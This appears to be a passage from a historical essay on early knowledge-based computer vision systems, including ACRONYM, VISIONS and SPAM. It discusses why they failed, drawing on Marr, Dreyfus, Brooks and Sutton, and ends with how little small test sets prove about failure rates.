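Both became available in the next decade, although computers remained slow for the task. Even low-resolution colour video, at 256 by 256 pixels and 30 frames a second, produces over 5.8 million bytes of raw data a second. Most of the large systems therefore worked on single photographs, and some took hours to process each one.

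### ACRONYM: predicting how an aircraft will look

Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at Stanford University wanted a system that could recognise whole classes of objects from many viewpoints. *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, 1979) describes their system, ACRONYM, in which the user modelled each object as a set of solid parts. Each part was a shape swept along an axis, so a circle moving along a straight line gave the cylinder of a fuselage. A dimension could be a range instead of a single number, so one model could cover a class. In Brooks's main example, published in 1981, a model of wide-bodied airliners had the Lockheed L-1011 and the Boeing 747 as special cases.

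A separate set of rules about geometry and cameras used the solid model to predict what would appear in the picture, such as a long strip for the fuselage and two more strips for the wings, joined to it at certain angles. Other programs had already reduced the photograph to simple shapes like these. ACRONYM searched for a group of shapes that fitted the prediction, then used their measurements to narrow the ranges in the model and the possible positions of the camera.

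An example with invented measurements shows how much this could achieve. Suppose the model allows fuselages from 54 to 71 metres long, roughly the lengths of an L-1011 and a standard 747. If the camera points straight down from a height H, a fuselage of length L is f × L/H long in the picture, where f is the focal length. If f is 0.15 metres and the fuselage measures 4 millimetres in the picture, the camera's height is 37.5 × L, or between 2,025 and about 2,660 metres.

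If another fuselage in the same photograph measures 5.2 millimetres, that aircraft must be 1.3 times as long. The model allows nothing longer than 71 metres, so the shorter aircraft can be at most 54.6 metres long. The longer one must be at least 70.2 metres long. The program can now tell the two types apart and narrow the camera's height to a range of less than 25 metres.

The calculation depends on the strips being the right length. If the tail of the shorter aircraft blends into the tarmac, its strip might measure only 3.5 millimetres. The other aircraft would then have to be at least 80 metres long, which exceeds the model's maximum. Unless the program allows for an error that large, it can't accept both strips as airliners, although each is plausible on its own.

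Brooks illustrated ACRONYM with a few aerial photographs, which show that the method could work but not how often it did. ACRONYM's main advantage was that its geometric rules applied to any object the user could model. A new type of aircraft needed a new model, but no new rules about how it looked from each direction.

This advantage holds only for objects with a definite shape. Draper, Hanson and Riseman pointed out in *Knowledge-Directed Vision* (1996) that houses have no single fixed three-dimensional shape. A researcher could divide houses into narrower classes with simpler shapes, but might have to keep dividing until each class contained only one house. Brooks later became a prominent critic of symbolic AI.

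### VISIONS: a separate program for each kind of object

Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman at the University of Massachusetts first reported on VISIONS in 1978, and their group refined it for eleven years. It labelled objects in colour photographs of houses and roads, many of them in New England. Its later version, the Schema System, had a small program called a schema for each kind of object. Each schema specified which features to look for, in what order, and how to combine the evidence.

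Each kind of object had its own schema, so the group could use different features for each. A house usually has no more than two main colours, so counting colours helps to identify it. The range of greens and browns in a tree, together with the texture of its leaves, is distinctive, but counting those colours is almost meaningless.

Standard programs first extracted lines and regions from the photograph. A starting schema, such as the one for road scenes, then called up schemas for objects likely to be present. These schemas ran at the same time and posted their results on a "blackboard", a shared store of messages. If the road schema found a road, for example, the system could search for telephone poles beside it. The stop-sign schema could also use the road's position, even if the road schema had already finished.

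The schema for painted lane markings used two methods. One selected regions that were near a road and had a suitable colour, texture and direction. The other selected long, high-contrast lines, joined broken ones and looked for parallel pairs that could be the two sides of a marking. If a selected region lay between such a pair, both methods supported it.

Each guess had one of five levels of confidence, from "no evidence" to "strong belief". For each object, the builders wrote rules about which evidence should raise or lower a guess's level. Schemas could also produce conflicting guesses. In one illustration, the road and foliage schemas both listed the same region as part of their object, and the blackboard recorded the conflict.

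VisionBib describes a method in VISIONS that set its thresholds by measuring known regions, such as grass and sky, in a set of training pictures, rather than relying on the builders' judgement. Once the program had found the region that best matched its model of grass, it looked for similar regions in the same picture, so it could adjust to a photograph in which all the grass was unusually yellow. General constraints, such as grass being below sky, helped settle the final labels.

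In 1989 Draper and colleagues presented interpretations of seven photographs of house and road scenes. Draper and colleagues wrote in 1996 that their crude way of combining evidence had worked "surprisingly well" on such scenes. They suggested that many scenes contain enough redundant evidence for a system to succeed without combining it in the best way. Sloman relied on the same property when he assumed a cognitively friendly world. Seven photographs are too few to show how common such redundancy is.

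The system failed mostly because objects of the same class varied and because viewpoints changed. The knowledge base described houses as having windows and windows as having shutters. When the group tried the system on a house without shutters, they had to loosen the description, which made the system more likely to mistake other objects for houses.

Viewpoint caused the same trouble. A window looks like a rectangle when the camera faces it and a trapezoid when the camera moves to one side. If the camera can be anywhere, the window can look like almost any four-sided shape. The Schema System described objects mainly by their two-dimensional appearance from standard positions, such as a driver's view along a two-lane road. Allowing more positions meant accepting more shapes for each object, and a photograph of a street contains many four-sided patches that are not windows.

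### SPAM: rules about airports

McKeown, Harvey and McDermott avoided much of the viewpoint problem in *Rule-Based Interpretation of Aerial Imagery* (1985) by using photographs taken from above. Their Carnegie Mellon University system, SPAM, had to find the runways, taxiways, hangars and other parts of an airport. It stored its knowledge as production rules, each of which specified an action to take when certain conditions held. According to VisionBib, this version had more than 300 rules.

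Two years later, McKeown and Harvey (1987) explained in *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation* that the group took most of SPAM's rules from books on airport design and some from studying photographs. They preferred sizes and positions to colour. They argued that VISIONS depended on direct links such as blue for sky and green for grass, so many of its rules would be useless on a black-and-white copy of the same photograph, even though the layout of the scene would be the same. SPAM's measurements were in metres on the ground, so a change in the scale of the photograph did not require new rules.

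SPAM worked in four phases:

1. It gave each region one or more possible labels, based on properties such as size and shape. A long, straight region might be a runway, a taxiway or a road.
2. It tested pairs of labels for consistency. Taxiways should meet runways, for example, and terminal buildings should be next to areas where aircraft park. Each successful test increased the confidence of both labels.
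3. It grouped labels that supported one another into functional areas. A terminal area could contain terminal buildings, car parks, roads and aircraft parking.
4. It combined functional areas into a model of the whole airport and resolved any conflicts between them.

The third phase could also predict missing parts. A group of runways and taxiways could prompt a search for grass between them, but a single runway could not, so one wrong label was less likely to lead to others.

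McKeown and Harvey also wrote software that generated most of the rules from short descriptions. They used it to rebuild the airport version and to make a new version for suburban housing. By this time the handwritten airport version had over 500 rules:

| Rules for | Airport, handwritten | Airport, rebuilt | Suburb | Control rules shared by the rebuilt versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions | 120 | 54 | 32 | 37 |
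| Checking consistency | 304 | 297 | 99 | 7 |
| Forming functional areas | 23 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Building models | 50 | 6 | 1 | 35 |
| Other control | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The suburban version is good evidence that the four phases were not specific to airports. Its builders developed the rules on two photographs and tried them on a third. They considered the resulting groups of houses and roads quite good, and similar to those of an earlier University of Maryland system that used the same photographs.

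### How a house could become a driveway

The suburban photograph was fairly simple, but the segmentation program still missed several houses, found only parts of others, and broke roads and driveways into pieces. McKeown and Harvey did not trace any of these errors to a wrong label, but we can use their published rules to work out how one could cause a hypothetical house to be mislabeled.

The house is 14 metres by 10, and trees shade most of its roof. The shaded part is as dark as the lawn, so the segmentation program merges the two. It leaves a sunlit strip of roof 14 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, which then passes through SPAM's phases:

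1. The rule for houses requires a compact region, but the strip is long and thin. It also has an area of 49 square metres, when the rule requires 50 to 150, and it is narrower than the minimum of 10 metres. SPAM does not label it a house. A strip of this size could easily be a driveway, and the patch of lawn and shaded roof could be grass.
2. Driveways often lie beside grass and near roads, so tests for these relationships would support the wrong labels.
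3. A house area has to start from a region with the label "house". There isn't one here, so SPAM forms no house area. The strip can instead join a road area, which may contain driveways.
4. SPAM has a special check for regions that might be either a house or a driveway. It compares two photographs taken from different positions to measure the region's height. But no region has both labels, so there is no conflict and the check never runs.

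After the segmentation error, SPAM applies its rules correctly in every phase. The height check could easily have distinguished a roof from a driveway, but SPAM would use it only if an earlier phase had identified a possible house.

Better segmentation would prevent this error. To separate such errors from faults in the rules, McKeown and Harvey also ran SPAM on regions that a person had outlined by hand. They found that interpreting even good regions took a lot of further knowledge. They also warned that researchers can adapt their rules without noticing to one segmentation program's habits, such as dividing objects into too many pieces. Switching to a better program could then make the results worse.

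### New airports

The handwritten version of SPAM interpreted scenes of Washington National, Los Angeles International and Moffett Field in California. The rebuilt version gave similar results on these three, but McKeown and Harvey reported "mixed results" when they tried it on Dulles, Andrews Air Force Base and San Francisco. They responded by preparing versions with more kinds of buildings, taxiways and roads.

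By 1993 SPAM had over 600 rules. Harvey and Tambe (1993), in *Experiments in Knowledge Refinement for a Large Rule-Based System*, counted the correct and incorrect labels in its hangar areas at four airports:

| Airport | Correct labels | Incorrect labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffett Field | 19 | 111 | 15% |
| Washington National | 42 | 209 | 17% |
| San Francisco | 46 | 235 | 16% |
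| Dulles | 136 | 576 | 19% |

These figures make SPAM look worse than it was. Harvey and Tambe chose hangar areas because earlier work had shown that SPAM handled them badly, and they counted the labels after the third phase, before SPAM had resolved its conflicts. Still, the final phase had to find the correct labels among four to six times as many incorrect ones.

The researchers tried to improve the rules about distance. An expert marked which pairs of objects satisfied each rule, and a program then tested every possible threshold to find the one that best matched the expert's answers. Some thresholds changed a lot: two hangars had originally supported each other if they were within 200 metres, but the new limit was 70.

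At Washington National, the new thresholds removed 42 incorrect labels and lost only 4 correct ones. At Dulles they removed 133 incorrect labels but also lost 62 of the 136 correct ones. Harvey and Tambe scored the thresholds by subtracting the number of correct labels lost from the number of incorrect labels removed, so both results counted as improvements. They recognised that this score was weak because it would rise even if SPAM produced no hangar areas at all.

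No single setting was best for every airport. They concluded that Moffett Field needed the widest limits they had tried, while the other airports did better with narrower ones. They suggested that several models of particular airports might work better than one general model. That would help with airports similar to those already modelled, but someone would still have to decide which model suited a new airport.

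Harvey and Tambe had expected the expert's answers to help more. Their method adjusted each rule separately because they assumed the rules were largely independent. But when they turned off the distance rules for hangars, the areas usually became only slightly smaller, because other rules supported many of the same labels. This overlap made SPAM less dependent on any one rule, but it also meant that correcting a rule might have little effect on the final result.

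The overlap also made errors hard to trace. A typical interpretation applied rules 50,000 to 400,000 times and took two to four hours of computer time. Barrow and Tenenbaum's concern about slow computers still applied because Harvey and Tambe could not test many combinations of changes. A faster computer would have let them run more experiments, but it would not have removed the differences between airports.

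### The cost of adding knowledge

Draper and colleagues were unusual in reporting how long it took to write their system's knowledge. The knowledge base for road scenes covered about twenty objects and took one person one and a half months, or roughly a day and a half of work per object. At that rate, a thousand objects would take one person over six years.

The real effort would probably be greater, because each new object can affect the others. In the early version of VISIONS, any message on the blackboard could trigger any piece of knowledge, so knowledge about a new object could interfere with recognizing an old one. The group gave each schema a private memory partly to prevent this. McKeown and Harvey had the same problem with the handwritten version of SPAM, where rule changes often caused unforeseen interactions. Their rebuilt version removed direct references between rules in the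 same phase, but Harvey and Tambe's results show that the rules' effects still overlapped.

SPAM's rule counts give a rough idea of how the work grew. The rebuilt airport version had nine kinds of objects, compared with four in the suburban version, but it had three times as many consistency rules. A new kind of object may need rules that relate it to every existing kind. Two versions are too few to establish a trend, but McKeown and Harvey also expected the consistency rules to grow the most.

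After writing each schema, the Massachusetts group tested it on sample pictures, noted the failures and redesigned it. Faults in how a schema combined evidence were fairly easy to repair, but if it used its methods in the wrong order, someone had to debug a complicated program. Sometimes no existing method could extract the necessary feature, and developing one could become a major research project. Even borrowing a method from another laboratory could be slow, because about half of those available were written in the programming language C and the group had to rewrite them in Lisp.

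Draper and colleagues later attributed the successes of this generation of systems to a "small world assumption". A system could work well if its scenes contained few kinds of objects and those objects varied little. As its builders added more kinds of scenes, they had to loosen the descriptions and store more knowledge, and the available methods for measuring depth and shape were too weak to make up for the looser descriptions. The group blamed these methods for much of the failure, and also blamed the lack of any theory for choosing which method to use next, which programmers had decided case by case.

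This account comes from researchers who hoped to continue the work, and they were optimistic that newer methods had largely solved the problem of measuring depth and shape. Their criticism of their own system is more convincing, because they described specific failures and had little reason to exaggerate them. They still defended some of its ideas, including using context, such as expecting telephone poles where there is a road, and keeping separate knowledge for each kind of object.

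### Learning which method to use

In *Generalizing recognition strategies*, Draper (1993) noted that researchers often had to rebuild such systems "from scratch" for a new kind of scene. His Schema Learning System automated part of this work. Its users supplied training pictures and a library of methods for finding lines, regions and shapes. The program built a sequence of methods that recognised the object in the first picture, then generalised it whenever a later picture required it.

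A later version, which Draper and colleagues described in 1996, learned by trial and error how to find rectangular roofs in aerial photographs. In each of ten trials, it trained on nine pictures and then correctly found a roof in a tenth. The experiment was small and involved only one kind of object, but no one had to choose the order of the program's methods by hand.

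## Why did these systems fail?

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why hand-built vision programs failed, and three failures are useful for testing them. A filter that uses Huffman's catalogue deletes every interpretation of a cube when one inner line is missing. POPEYE performed poorly when its pictures became very messy. SPAM could label part of a roof as a driveway if the segmentation program had merged the rest of the roof with the lawn. These failures may have different causes, so an explanation that fits one may not apply to the others.

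### Artificial pictures

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who went to MIT in 1973, at first thought vision programs performed poorly mainly because they could use so little knowledge. He and Hewitt argued this in *Video Ergo Scio* (1973). They admired Waltz's program but objected that it held its knowledge of blocks only as a list of junction labels. If several lines were missing, the program could not use facts about a block's solid shape to work out where the lines should be.

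In 1973, Marr co-wrote a proposal to write out the knowledge a program would need to see models made from Fischertechnik, a construction kit of metal and plastic parts. The program would use a guess about the whole model to interpret its details, so it might conclude that a black patch had to be "the fourth wheel". At that time, Marr favoured both top-down guidance and a small artificial world.

Marr later changed his mind about what should guide the early stages of vision. In *Representing Visual Information* (1977), he argued that these stages should rely on information in the image and on general facts about surfaces, and that knowledge of particular objects should come later.

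One of David Marr's examples was stereo vision. He and Tomaso Poggio used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of pictures made of random-looking dots. The pictures are identical except that some patches of dots are shifted sideways, and a person who views one picture with each eye sees those patches at different depths. To recover the depths, a program has to decide which dot in the left picture matches which dot in the right. If half the cells contain dots and the program considers seven possible shifts, each dot will have about three false matches besides the true one.

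Marr and Poggio's program used two rules to remove the false matches. Each dot can have only one match, because a mark on a surface can be in only one place at a time. Neighbouring dots usually have similar depths, because most surfaces are continuous. The program repeatedly strengthened matches whose neighbours had the same depth and weakened rival matches for the same dot. After 14 rounds it had recovered a set of layers shaped like an upside-down wedding cake. Marr came to doubt that people use this method, but it showed that a program could recover such a shape from general rules, without information about any specific object.

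Marr thought segmentation had progressed slowly because researchers wanted regions that matched objects, and brightness values can't settle what counts as an object. He asked whether a head is an object, whether it still is one when it is part of a body, and what a program should do about a man on horseback. Other researchers had therefore used knowledge of particular scenes, such as offices and landscapes, to guide segmentation. Marr thought a program should first work out the distance and slope of each visible surface, which are definite physical quantities, and then look for objects.

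Reducing images to a line drawing before interpreting them discards depth information that can reveal a missing edge. For example, two cameras 6.5 centimetres apart might view a 10-centimetre cube with one upright edge facing them, 200 centimetres away. If the two side faces are equally bright, that edge is invisible, but the corners at its ends can still be seen. The outer edges of the two faces are about 207 centimetres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the corners on the near edge shift by 32.5 pixels between the two images, and those on the outer edges shift by about 31.4. If the two faces were one flat face, the middle corners would be as far away as the outer ones, so the difference of about one pixel shows that there must be a fold between them.

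The shaded roof is a similar case, because a roof and a lawn can be equally dark but are at different heights. SPAM checked height too late to help, whereas Marr's approach would measure it first. Whether this would have worked at the time is less clear, since the Massachusetts group found the available methods for measuring depth too weak.

### Cartoons, mist and foliage

William Clocksin of Edinburgh argued that research on pictures, including digitised photographs, was irrelevant to how people and animals see the objects around them. Horn complained that researchers might have ignored the raw image for too long.

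Sloman and Owen replied in *Why Visual Systems Process Sketches*, a paper in the 1980 AISB proceedings. They agreed that most programs worked on images without colour, movement or stereo depth, and praised Horn's own work on images. But they pointed out that people can do everyday tasks with one eye shut, in poor light or through foliage. Stereo vision and movement also give little help with a distant, motionless scene. People do not necessarily need a source of information just because they normally use it.

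They also thought the ease with which people understand sketches was a clue to how ordinary vision works. In their theory, the higher levels of a visual system always work from incomplete, simplified descriptions supplied by the lower levels. A cartoon supplies a similar description directly. This would explain why the toddlers they had watched responded to cartoons without the kind of struggle that learning to read involves.

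Two experiments they cited give this some support. In 1962 the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that a child who had seen almost no pictures before the age of 19 months could then name familiar objects in line drawings. In 1956 T. A. Ryan and Carol Schwartz showed people photographs, shaded drawings, line drawings and cartoons of the same things for a fraction of a second. People needed the least time for the cartoons and the most for the accurate line drawings, so leaving out detail does not help by itself. A cartoonist also exaggerates the features that matter, which a line finder does not.

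Sloman and Owen also extended the idea of a cognitively friendly world. Besides a limited range of objects, they counted two other conditions as friendly: light that carries plenty of information about surfaces, and a scarcity of misleading coincidences, such as two unrelated edges lining up. Marr's methods depend mostly on the information in the light, while POPEYE depended on a limited range of objects and on coincidences being rare. The methods are therefore useful in different conditions:

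| | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Good view | Image information and knowledge of objects both help, so recognition can be fast | Image information helps |
| Poor view | Knowledge of objects helps | Neither helps much |

The two sides agreed on more than they seemed to. Marr accepted that a map of surfaces was a poor basis for recognition and proposed a later stage that would describe whole objects. Sloman and Owen accepted that a visual system should be driven mainly by its data but, unlike Marr, wanted recognition to begin before the description of surfaces was complete.

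Both sides also used artificial pictures. Random-dot stereograms contain depth but no recognisable objects in either half. POPEYE's pictures showed familiar letters with almost no depth. Each group chose pictures that isolated the process it considered important, so success on them could not show how much that process contributes to ordinary vision.

The reply best supports studying sketches. It does not show that a program built for sketches will work on natural scenes, because even a degraded natural view often contains information that a sketch lacks. An animal behind foliage may be almost invisible until it moves or the viewer steps to one side. A program that reads single still pictures can't use either kind of movement.

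### Acting on incomplete evidence

Sloman and Owen also described a timing problem in POPEYE. Its processes ran at the same time, so a process looking for letters often had to act before the processes looking for lines and bars had finished. This problem had little to do with the kind of picture POPEYE read.

Some gaps were easy to handle. If POPEYE had found most of an E but no corner at the bottom, the letter could only be E or F, and the other letters in the word could usually settle which. Deciding whether two separate strokes belonged together was harder, because the answer often depended on what lay near them. If POPEYE had found nothing nearby, there might be nothing there, or the program might not have finished examining that part of the picture. Frank O'Gorman pointed out that a program that completes each stage before starting the next avoids this problem, since anything it has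 not found by the end of a stage must be missing from the image.

Early versions of POPEYE used whatever evidence had arrived and relied on later processing to correct mistakes. The group reduced the errors by making each level wait until the evidence reached a threshold that depended on the statistics of the picture. POPEYE still had to undo each remaining mistake and everything it had inferred from it. The group then changed the program so that, before drawing conclusions about a small area, the higher levels could make the lower levels finish processing it. Sloman and Owen thought it might be better for every level to keep recalculating its guesses as new evidence arrived, but this would require a lot of computation for the computers of the time and be hard to control.

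This problem may explain some of POPEYE's trouble with messy pictures, since more noise would produce more false fragments and therefore more conclusions to undo. But Sloman and Owen did not trace any particular failure to it. It also can't explain the failure on the damaged cube. The filter had the whole drawing from the start and failed because it treated the missing line as evidence that no line existed.

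### Small worlds

In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers had been wrong to expect success in small artificial worlds to lead to success in the real one. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had called these simplified domains, such as the blocks world, "micro-worlds" in a 1970 research proposal at MIT.

Minsky and Papert called each micro-world a fairyland, so simple that "almost every statement" about it would be false of the real world. They defended micro-worlds as models that could suggest ideas and make useful predictions despite being false, and they planned to develop a collection of them.

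Dreyfus argued that combining micro-worlds would never reproduce the everyday world. The "worlds" of business and the theatre are parts of a shared way of life and make sense only against that background. Anyone who understands business, for example, already understands promises, money, trust and much else. Micro-worlds leave this background out, so joining several together does not supply it.

He gave chairs as an example. Deck chairs, dentists' chairs and beanbag chairs have no shape in common. They are all chairs because of how people use them, and that use depends on their having bodies that bend in certain places and get tired. A program that stores chair shapes will therefore keep encountering chairs that don't match them. ACRONYM had the same difficulty with houses.

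The argument depends on how simplified models combine. In physics, a student can ignore friction at first and add it later. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. If the coefficient of friction is 0.2, friction reduces this by 1.7, to 3.2. The better calculation still includes the first result, even though no real slope is frictionless.

Researchers could sometimes extend the blocks world in this way, as Waltz did when he added shadows to Huffman's scheme. Missing lines were harder to accommodate because they undermined the rule the filter depends on. Whether a small world can be extended therefore depends on what it leaves out, and researchers could not always tell in advance.

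Sloman's approach offers a different answer to Dreyfus, although Sloman and Owen were replying to critics within vision research. They admitted that the field had concentrated on a few cases that were easy to treat mathematically. In their theory, a visual system has many overlapping domains, such as outlines, surfaces, stick figures and kinds of movement, rather than a set of complete miniature worlds joined together. The same domain can help with many tasks. Learning to see often means connecting a new domain to the existing ones, as when an artist learns to see the muscles in a body or a child learns to see when it is safe to cross a road.

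On this view, a program that handles strokes well could be part of a larger system even if a world made only of strokes is nothing like ours. Dreyfus could answer that the everyday background matters for choosing the relevant part in each situation. Sloman and Owen acknowledged that they did not know how a working system should represent so many kinds of knowledge or decide when to use them.

Dreyfus's argument fits SPAM's trouble with new airports and the Massachusetts group's trouble with a house that had no shutters. In both cases, the builders had written descriptions that suited a few scenes, and the program had no general understanding to fall back on. But the damaged cube is a failure inside a micro-world. The scene contains only a block, and the program fails because its drawing of the block is faulty. POPEYE also had trouble with capital letters that it was built to recognize.

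### Who did the abstracting?

Rodney Brooks, who had built ACRONYM, argued in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* that researchers had done the hardest part of the work themselves by deciding which features of a situation mattered and describing it in those terms. He considered that work the essence of intelligence.

His example was a hungry person sitting on a chair in a room where bananas hang just out of reach. A young child who saw a photograph of the scene could suggest a plan. Instead of the photograph, researchers gave their planning programs a few symbols, such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, and a few facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair. The researchers had already left out the chair's colour, the person's clothes and the pattern on the wall, so the programs had little left to do except search a short list of actions.

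Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without making a complete symbolic description of them. In one robot, the lowest layer of control treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a stronger force for nearer objects. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensing directly to movement, so the robot could do something useful before its builders added the next. Brooks thought researchers should test complete systems in the real world from the beginning, because "anything less provides a candidate with which we can delude ourselves".

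The early blocks programs fit his description closely. Guzmán read the coordinates of corners off a photograph by eye, so SEE never had to find a line. A program that starts from a perfect drawing cannot handle a line finder's mistakes, as the damaged cube shows.

SPAM is a difficult case for Brooks, because it still needed a great deal of knowledge after a person had done the abstracting by outlining the regions. POPEYE is difficult for him too. Its designers chose the six domains, but the program had to find the lines, bars and letters itself among scattered dots, and working from this less processed data did not make it reliable.

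Brooks's robots also depended on suitable surroundings. Horswill, who built Polly at Brooks's laboratory, gave it no list of symbols, but his assumptions about the floor determined in advance what it needed to detect. Polly was distinctive because it worked in an ordinary office building rather than one prepared for it, so Horswill could learn from its failures which of those assumptions were false.

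In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, a reply published the same year as Brooks's paper, the philosopher David Kirsh questioned how far the approach could go. A robot can avoid a wall by reacting to it, but many human activities depend on things that are not present, such as a plan for tomorrow. Even filling in a hidden letter while reading takes stored knowledge of words.

### Written and learned knowledge

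Another explanation is that visual knowledge is too extensive and irregular for anyone to write down, so programs have to learn it. The Massachusetts group needed a day and a half of work for each object, and SPAM needed different distance limits at different airports. Both facts support this explanation. People can also recognise a hangar without being able to say how far apart hangars usually are.

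The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this argument more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He claimed that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helped at first but later held back progress, and that general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. His examples from vision included searching for edges and describing objects as generalised cylinders, the swept shapes that ACRONYM used.

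Brooks disagreed in *A Better Lesson*, published the same month. He pointed out that people had designed the most successful image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. People were now using their knowledge to design the learning system rather than to describe objects. Both approaches require people to write something, so the disagreement on that point is about what they should write.

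Learning also has to be applied to the part of the system that makes the mistake. Harvey and Tambe used an expert's answers to adjust distance limits, but those limits can't separate a shaded roof from a lawn once another program has merged them. A system that learned how to divide the image might keep them apart, provided its training pictures included enough shaded roofs.

The failure on the cube is harder to blame on handwritten knowledge. Huffman's catalogue of corner labellings is short, and it is complete for the corners it covers. A program that learned those labellings from perfect drawings would end up with the same list and fail in the same way. A program trained on damaged drawings might learn to allow for missing lines, but a researcher could also write that allowance by hand, as Waltz partly did.

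Sloman doubted that general-purpose learning from data would be enough. In notes to the online edition of his 1978 book, which he updated until 2019, he wrote that the successes of statistical and deep learning were "narrowly bounded by the data used". He thought people can go further because they form theories about how things work and what is possible.

Sloman's main example came from numbers. If every cup on a table has its own saucer, every saucer has its own spoon, and nothing is left over, there must be as many cups as spoons. He observed that children often understand that the numbers must match by the age of five or six. A program that had examined thousands of tables might predict the match every time without any basis for ruling out an exception.

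Huffman's reasoning about solid corners is a similar case in vision. It shows that an L with two convex lines cannot occur in his world, even in drawings no one has made yet. A program that learned only from examples might find that no such L had appeared, which is weaker evidence. But people worked out the geometry and gave Waltz's program the results, so Sloman's objection applies to hand-built programs too. He acknowledged that neuroscience had not yet explained how people make such discoveries. His remarks about data concern the learning systems of the 2010s and would need testing again on later ones.

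Sloman and Owen suggested that evolution might build in facts that hold almost everywhere, such as that many objects are rigid, while each animal learns about the local plants, animals and buildings. This division resembles Marr's distinction between general constraints and knowledge of particular objects.

### Too little knowledge and computing power

In the late 1970s Sloman also thought that vision programs had too little knowledge and too little computing power. He and Owen listed some of what was missing. A program would need to represent far more than POPEYE could, including bags, strings, grooves, rims and hollows, and relations between them, such as a groove running across a hollow. It would also need to recognise actions such as folding and twisting.

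Some researchers hoped that organising knowledge better would let programs use more of it. In *Representing Knowledge of the Visual World*, Havens and Mackworth described Mapsee2, a successor to Mackworth's program for sketch maps. They reported that storing its knowledge in schemas overcame some of the limitations of methods like Waltz filtering.

Computing power influenced which methods researchers were willing to try. Marr and Hewitt noted that finding simple blobs and bars was easy in principle, but on the computers of 1973 it took as long as extracting a line drawing, which was much more informative. Searching an image of 256 by 256 pixels for bars of five sizes in twelve directions would take about 885 million multiplications if each test multiplied a patch of 15 by 15 brightness values by fixed weights. A computer that could do 200,000 multiplications a second would need about 74 minutes.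 This helps explain why researchers preferred line drawings, even though these left out so much.

Slow computers therefore contributed indirectly to the failure on the damaged cube. But once researchers had chosen line drawings, more speed would not have helped, because the filter already ran quickly and reached the wrong result. More speed might have helped POPEYE, whose designers wanted every level to keep revising its guesses but could not easily get enough computing power. With faster computers, SPAM's builders could have run more experiments, but they would still have had to decide what to change.

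Sloman and Owen also argued that faster hardware would not be enough. A machine can have a separate edge detector for every point of the image, all working at once, but it can't easily have a detector for every possible view of a tiger. Recognizing even a tiger with a fixed outline would take 3.6 million detectors to cover 10,000 positions, ten sizes and 36 directions, and real tigers bend, turn and disappear behind trees. A program has to assemble the tiger from parts whose positions it does not know in advance, so it needs a good way to decide which parts belong together.

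## What can success on easy pictures show, then and now?

The explanations for the early failures are hard to test against one another, partly because few researchers measured how often their programs failed. Waltz printed example drawings, the Massachusetts group printed seven interpreted photographs, and Sloman gave no success rate for POPEYE. Readers could see that each program had worked on some pictures, but not how often it would work on others.

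### How researchers judged the early programs

A typical paper of the 1970s or 1980s explained a method and illustrated it with a few pictures, which the author had usually chosen. In *Methodology for Experimental Computer Vision*, Haralick (1989) criticised the many experiments that showed results on only a few images, and the many run under essentially the same conditions. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recalled the practical reasons for this: computers had too little power and memory, and researchers had few large sets of test images to share and no tradition of repeating one another's tests.

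Keith Price, who compiled VisionBib, complained in 1986 that the field had too many papers and too few good comparisons. *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better (No You Can't)…* (2009), a web note about Price's article of the same name, reports that he checked about 42 papers for the size of their data sets and the clarity of their problem statements. Price wanted researchers to get and run one another's programs to better understand the limits of their own.

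Haralick published a different complaint in the same year, *Computer Vision Theory: The Lack Thereof*. In *Pros and Cons Against Performance Characterization of Vision Algorithms*, a 1996 workshop paper, Förstner noted that Haralick and Price held different views but agreed that the field lacked theory to go with its programs. A theory of a method predicts which pictures it can handle, as Horswill's habitat constraints did for Polly, and a test can then check the prediction.

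In 1991 Ramesh Jain and Thomas Binford published *Ignorance, Myopia, and Naivete in Computer Vision Systems*. Binford had written half of MIT's line finder and devised the swept shapes that ACRONYM used. VisionBib's *3.6.2 Dialogs, Discussions and Debates* describes the article as a discussion of the failure to develop vision systems that work in general cases. Four replies appeared in the same issue, including Thomas Huang's "Computer Vision Needs More Experiments and Applications" and Kevin Bowyer and J. P. Jones's "Revolutions and Experimental Computer Vision". Förstner concluded from the exchange that researchers had to test their theories and programs on data to get more practical applications. Jain later wrote in *Research in Computer Vision (and many other fields)* that the article had been controversial and would still be relevant with a few changes.

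Without measurements, researchers had to judge methods by other criteria. Bowyer and Phillips (1998), in *Overview of Work in Empirical Evaluation of Computer Vision Algorithms*, mentioned elegance and mathematical sophistication as criteria, and warned that neither necessarily goes with good performance. A more mathematically sophisticated method can perform worse if it needs more specific assumptions and an application does not satisfy them. For example, the exact equations for the cut-off pyramid flatten the whole pyramid when one corner moves by one unit.

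### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a tester draws 20 pictures at random from those a program will receive in use, and the program interprets all 20 correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 13.9 per cent. The test rules out failure rates above 13.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that.

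| Random pictures, all interpreted correctly | Highest failure rate still possible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the Schema System's seven photographs had been a random sample, and the system had interpreted all of them perfectly, it could still have failed on a third of similar photographs. The ten successful trials of Draper's roof-finding program are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

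Checking that a program meets a strict requirement takes far more pictures than any of these groups used. Haralick (1992), in *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, gave the example of a program that must fail less than once in 1,000 times. He proposed testing it 10,000 times and allowing no more than nine failures.

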